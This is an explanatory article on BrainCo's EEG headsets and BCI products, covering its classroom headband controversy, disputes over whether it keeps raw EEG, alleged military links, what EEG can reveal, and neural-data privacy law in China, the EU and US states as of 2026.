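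Many companies will want those two or three places. China had more than 200 BCI businesses by late 2025, according to Xinhua's *Mind-machine tech leaps from lab to life, powering up future industry* (2025), and the Shanghai government counted 52 in one cluster in July 2026. Publicity may help BrainCo stand out among them, although the summary of the plan that Language Log reproduces does not name any chosen companies.

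On 5 March 2026 the Chinese government's annual work report listed BCIs among the "future industries" it would support, according to GMT Eight's *“Two Sessions” Spotlight And Multiple IPOs Propel Brain‑Computer Interface Sector Into Spotlight* (2026). GMT Eight, a news service for investors, overstates this by calling BCIs a "strategic emerging industry", a term Chinese planners use for a separate category of more mature industries.

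Much of the practical support goes to medicine. An analyst quoted by He and Wu says that Zhejiang, BrainCo's home province, now includes the fee for fitting non-invasive BCIs in its basic medical insurance. Hospitals are to begin a nationwide pilot of a Chinese-made system by 2027, according to China Daily's *Homegrown BCI system set to expand* (2026). A 2025 newsletter from Shanghai Jiao Tong University reports that China's drug and device regulator has issued standard terminology for medical devices that use BCIs. These measures could help BrainCo sell prosthetics and rehabilitation devices, but they have little relevance to a research tool for robot laboratories.

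### Headbands in the classroom

BrainCo's best-known dispute began with photographs of children wearing its black headbands at a primary school in eastern China. Electrodes in the headbands picked up EEG, software converted it into a measure of attention, and the teacher could see the results on a computer. BrainCo had introduced the headbands to Chinese classrooms in 2018.

The *Wall Street Journal* reported on the headbands the following year, and Chinese parents asked on social media whether their children had become laboratory rats. The local education bureau suspended their use within months. *CBS News* reported that a school in Boston also tried the headbands in 2019, but Hunterbrook could not establish whether the school bought any or only saw a demonstration.

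Even without the privacy problem, the attention scores were doubtful. Electrodes on the forehead easily pick up blinks and frowns. A child absorbed in a daydream may also look attentive, because the signal doesn't show what the child is paying attention to. A former BrainCo executive described reading meaningful brain waves this way as "pseudoscience-y". *Mind Your Mind* (2026), a guide from the European brain-research organisation EBRAINS, warns that devices sold to improve healthy children's performance often fail to do so.

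BrainCo later returned to schools. Hunterbrook found a government contract, dating from about four years after the scandal, for headbands in Ningxia, a region with a large Hui Muslim population. The contract describes them as a "cognitive intervention system" for children with special needs. Hunterbrook connects the order with the state's surveillance of Muslims in the region, but this connection is speculative because the article presents no evidence that anyone used the headbands to monitor religious or political views. Even without that claim, whether the headbands help the children and whether their families can refuse them are serious questions.

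### Where do the recordings go?

Hunterbrook published its investigation in September 2025 with the podcast *Pablo Torre Finds Out*. It mainly alleges that BrainCo has "likely harvested" EEG data from schoolchildren and elite athletes.

Both sides had money at stake. Hunterbrook shares some of its articles with an affiliated investment firm, Hunterbrook Capital, which may trade on them. Hunterbrook said the firm held no positions related to the article at publication, but that this could change. BrainCo was preparing to sell shares.

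A BrainCo spokesperson told Hunterbrook that all EEG data stays on the user's device and that the app deletes it after each use. FocusCalm's privacy policy, which BrainCo revised three days later, includes the same promise. According to the policy, only calculated scores go to BrainCo's servers, and nobody can reconstruct the EEG from them.

However, an older policy on BrainCo's website covered all the company's devices and listed raw EEG, attention level, location and gender among the data it collects. According to that policy, data from devices in the United States stayed on American servers, but BrainCo might share combined data with its foreign offices and with other companies. Both policies were online at the time of the investigation, and they contradicted each other.

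Han's statements in the 2019 interview are the strongest evidence that BrainCo once collected EEG on a large scale. He said that the company had recordings from more than 50,000 people, including over 6,000 students in Latin America, and that these recordings trained 90% of its models. He also claimed access through Harvard to the world's largest EEG database, but Harvard told Hunterbrook it knew nothing about the database. Han may therefore have exaggerated the 50,000 figure as well. The former executive doubted that BrainCo was collecting much data. After Hunterbrook contacted the company, the mention of the database disappeared from the published interview.

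Hunterbrook's other evidence is less conclusive than the article implies:

| Evidence | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Riccardo Ceccarelli, who trains athletes with FocusCalm, says sessions go to the "cloud" | Some data leaves the headband and phone | Whether it is raw EEG or only scores |
| Instructions for software developers describe brain data arriving every half second | Other companies' apps can receive EEG | Whether BrainCo receives it too |
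| A 2020 patent application describes sending data to cloud servers | BrainCo considered such a design | Whether any product uses it |

BrainCo very probably kept customers' EEG data in the past, and its public statements about this have been inconsistent. It is unclear whether the company still keeps raw EEG. Hunterbrook worries that the Chinese state could force BrainCo to hand over brain data, but does not show that BrainCo has given the state anyone's data. Daria Impiombato, an analyst at the Mercator Institute for China Studies, told the outlet that China's national security law is open-ended enough for the authorities to request any data they need.

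### The alleged military links

Hunterbrook also alleges that BrainCo is tied to China's military ambitions, partly because of its investors. CEC invested in BrainCo in 2017, and in 2021 the US government barred Americans from buying CEC's securities because of CEC's role in the defence industry. A fund belonging to Zhejiang province later invested 200 million yuan in BrainCo. State investment is common in Chinese technology companies and does not show that BrainCo does military work, but it could make a government request harder to refuse.

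The rest concerns BrainCo's partners. BrainCo supplies robotic hands to Unitree, which members of the US Congress have accused of links to the Chinese military. Along with 15 other firms, BrainCo signed a cooperation agreement on robots with Huawei, which is under sanctions. It has also reportedly worked with at least three universities close to the defence industry. However, Hunterbrook identifies no weapon or military project that uses BrainCo's technology.

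BrainCo denied working with the military. It said its contracts forbid customers from using its technology for military purposes, but did not answer when Hunterbrook asked how it enforces this. It accused Hunterbrook of "unsubstantiated speculation" and warned that it would hold the outlet responsible for damage to BrainCo's reputation.

### What EEG reveals about a person

How much this matters depends on what someone could learn from the recordings. Neuroscientists quoted by Hunterbrook compare EEG to listening from outside a stadium, where you can hear the crowd roar but cannot follow a conversation.

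A trained reader can still recognise sleep, drowsiness and sedation in an EEG recording, and may notice the sharp waves associated with epilepsy, even if the recording was made for another reason. EEG also differs enough between people that software can often match a new recording to someone whose EEG it already holds, though less reliably when the recordings come from different days. EMOTIV's *Privacy Policy* therefore goes too far in stating that EEG on its own "does not and cannot identify you", at least when someone has an earlier recording to compare.

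EEG can also reveal what a person recognises when they are shown the right pictures. In 2012 Ivan Martinovic and colleagues showed people wearing a consumer headset images that included banks, places and numbers, and looked for the P300 brain response to the ones that mattered to them. This reduced the uncertainty about their private information by roughly 15% to 40% compared with guessing. For a birth month, a 30% reduction is roughly equivalent to narrowing twelve possibilities to six. The attacker must control what is on the screen, so someone who only obtained a recording of imagined hand movements could not repeat the attack.

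Nobody can use an ordinary EEG recording to read a person's memories, political opinions or silent sentences. Nita Farahany, a law professor at Duke University, told Hunterbrook that a state might show citizens propaganda and record how their brains respond. A strong response might reveal somebody was paying attention, but it would be hard to tell whether they were angry, surprised or impressed.

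Xinhua reports that a model developed by the company INSIDE with a Shanghai hospital recognised Mandarin "phonemes" with over 83% accuracy. It doesn't say whether the signals came from the scalp or from electrodes inside patients' heads, where speech is much easier to decode. It also says Mandarin has more than 400 phonemes, which is roughly its number of syllables, so it may mean syllables. Without knowing how the signals were recorded and what was recognised, we can't tell from this figure what a headband can do.

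Farahany's more persuasive point is that better AI could extract more from old recordings. A company that keeps raw EEG could reanalyse it later, while one that keeps only scores would lose most of that ability. BrainBit, another headband maker, says that raw EEG never leaves the user's device but that it may store stress, attention and fatigue scores on its servers. That limit is sensible, but an employer or insurer would be far more interested in a year of daily fatigue scores than in an hour of unlabelled brain waves.

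### The rules in 2026

China and the European Union protect EEG data mainly through general privacy laws that do not mention it. Some American states have added neural data to their privacy laws. EBRAINS lists California, Colorado and Montana, and Connecticut's law followed in July 2026.

| Place | In force since | How the law treats EEG | Main protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, Personal Information Protection Law | November 2021 | Sensitive if it counts as health or biometric data, or comes from a child under 14 | Separate consent, a specific and necessary purpose, an impact assessment |
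| EU, General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | May 2018 | Personal data if it can be linked to someone, with extra protection if it reveals their health | A legal basis, and for health data explicit consent or another exception, such as research |
| California | January 2025 | Sensitive, including signals from nerves outside the brain and spinal cord | People can limit how companies use it |
| Colorado | August 2024 | Sensitive if used, or meant to be used, to identify someone | Consent |
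| Montana | October 2025 | Covered by an extended genetic-privacy law | Express consent |
| Connecticut | July 2026 | Sensitive, but only signals from the brain and spinal cord | Consent |

California's definition might cover the signals that control BrainCo's bionic hand, while Connecticut's would not. Colorado's could exclude a robot interface, because the decoder uses EEG to choose a command, not to identify the user.

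Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI that infers emotions from biometric data in schools and workplaces, except for medical or safety reasons. The European Commission's guidelines list measuring pupils' attention as an example of a banned use, so a European school would run a serious legal risk by adopting BrainCo's classroom headbands. China has no equivalent ban. Its 2024 ethics guidelines for BCI research call for informed consent and privacy protection but are not law.

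UNESCO's member states adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology in November 2025. It recommends that governments protect neural data and what EBRAINS calls "indirect neural data", such as eye movements that software can use to infer a mental state. It also advises against using neurotechnology on children except for treatment. The recommendation isn't binding, so its effect depends on whether countries write it into their laws.

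### A laboratory with 20 volunteers

Suppose a university buys BrainCo's platform and records 20 adults for an hour each while they try to make an arm pick up a cup. At the lowest setting, the platform samples 32 channels 250 times a second, which produces 28.8 million readings per person. The researchers also have the participants' names, consent forms and probably video.

The laboratory is responsible for the data because it decides what to record and why. BrainCo's legal role depends on what its software does with the recordings. If everything stays on the laboratory's computer, BrainCo has only sold a tool. If BrainCo stores recordings for the laboratory, it is a processor under European law and may use them only as the laboratory instructs. If it uses them to improve its own decoders, it becomes a controller with its own legal duties. BrainCo does not say in its launch texts which of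 these applies.

In China, the laboratory would need approval from an ethics committee. It should also treat the EEG recordings as sensitive data and get separate consent for them. Sending identifiable recordings to a partner abroad would generally require a standard contract or certification, even if the recordings came from only 20 people.

A European laboratory would also need ethics approval, and probably a formal assessment of the privacy risks. Replacing names with codes helps, but the recordings remain personal data as long as the laboratory keeps the list that links codes to names. If a BrainCo engineer in Hangzhou could see the recordings when logging in to fix a decoder, that would also count as a transfer to China, and the laboratory would need to show that the data was properly protected there. In May 2025 the Irish regulator fined TikTok €530 million, largely because staff in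 China could access European users' data.

The new state laws would do little to help volunteers at an American university, because California's applies to large for-profit businesses and Colorado's exempts data from regulated research on people. The volunteers would mostly depend on the ethics board and the consent form. Similar safeguards apply in South Korea, where Korea University's *Privacy Policy* (2026) limits its brain-signal app to people who are enrolled in an approved study and have given informed consent. Minors also need a parent's written permission. At the University of California, San Diego, NEATLabs' *PRIVACY POLICY* says that the laboratory shares no personal information from its app with other organisations.

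Wherever the laboratory is, its consent form should ask separately about taking part in the experiment, sharing data with BrainCo, and reusing the data to train other models. A volunteer might agree to the first and refuse the other two. Researchers often want to share recordings after removing names, and companies do this too. Neurable, an American EEG company, reserves the right to share such data for business purposes. EEG recordings can sometimes be matched to a person even without a name, so the form shouldn't promise complete anonymity.

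Volunteers should also know what happens if they withdraw. The laboratory can delete a recording, but a decoder already trained on it will retain some information from it unless the researchers retrain the decoder without that recording. The researchers also need a plan in case a recording shows signs of epilepsy, and they should ask about seizures beforehand if they use flickering lights.

The researchers can check some of BrainCo's data handling themselves. The headset needs Wi-Fi to reach the computer, but the Wi-Fi network does not have to be connected to the internet. They could first run the software offline, then reconnect it and record which servers it contacts and how much data it sends. An hour of 32-channel EEG takes up tens of megabytes, so a large upload after a session would be a reason to question BrainCo before recording anyone else.
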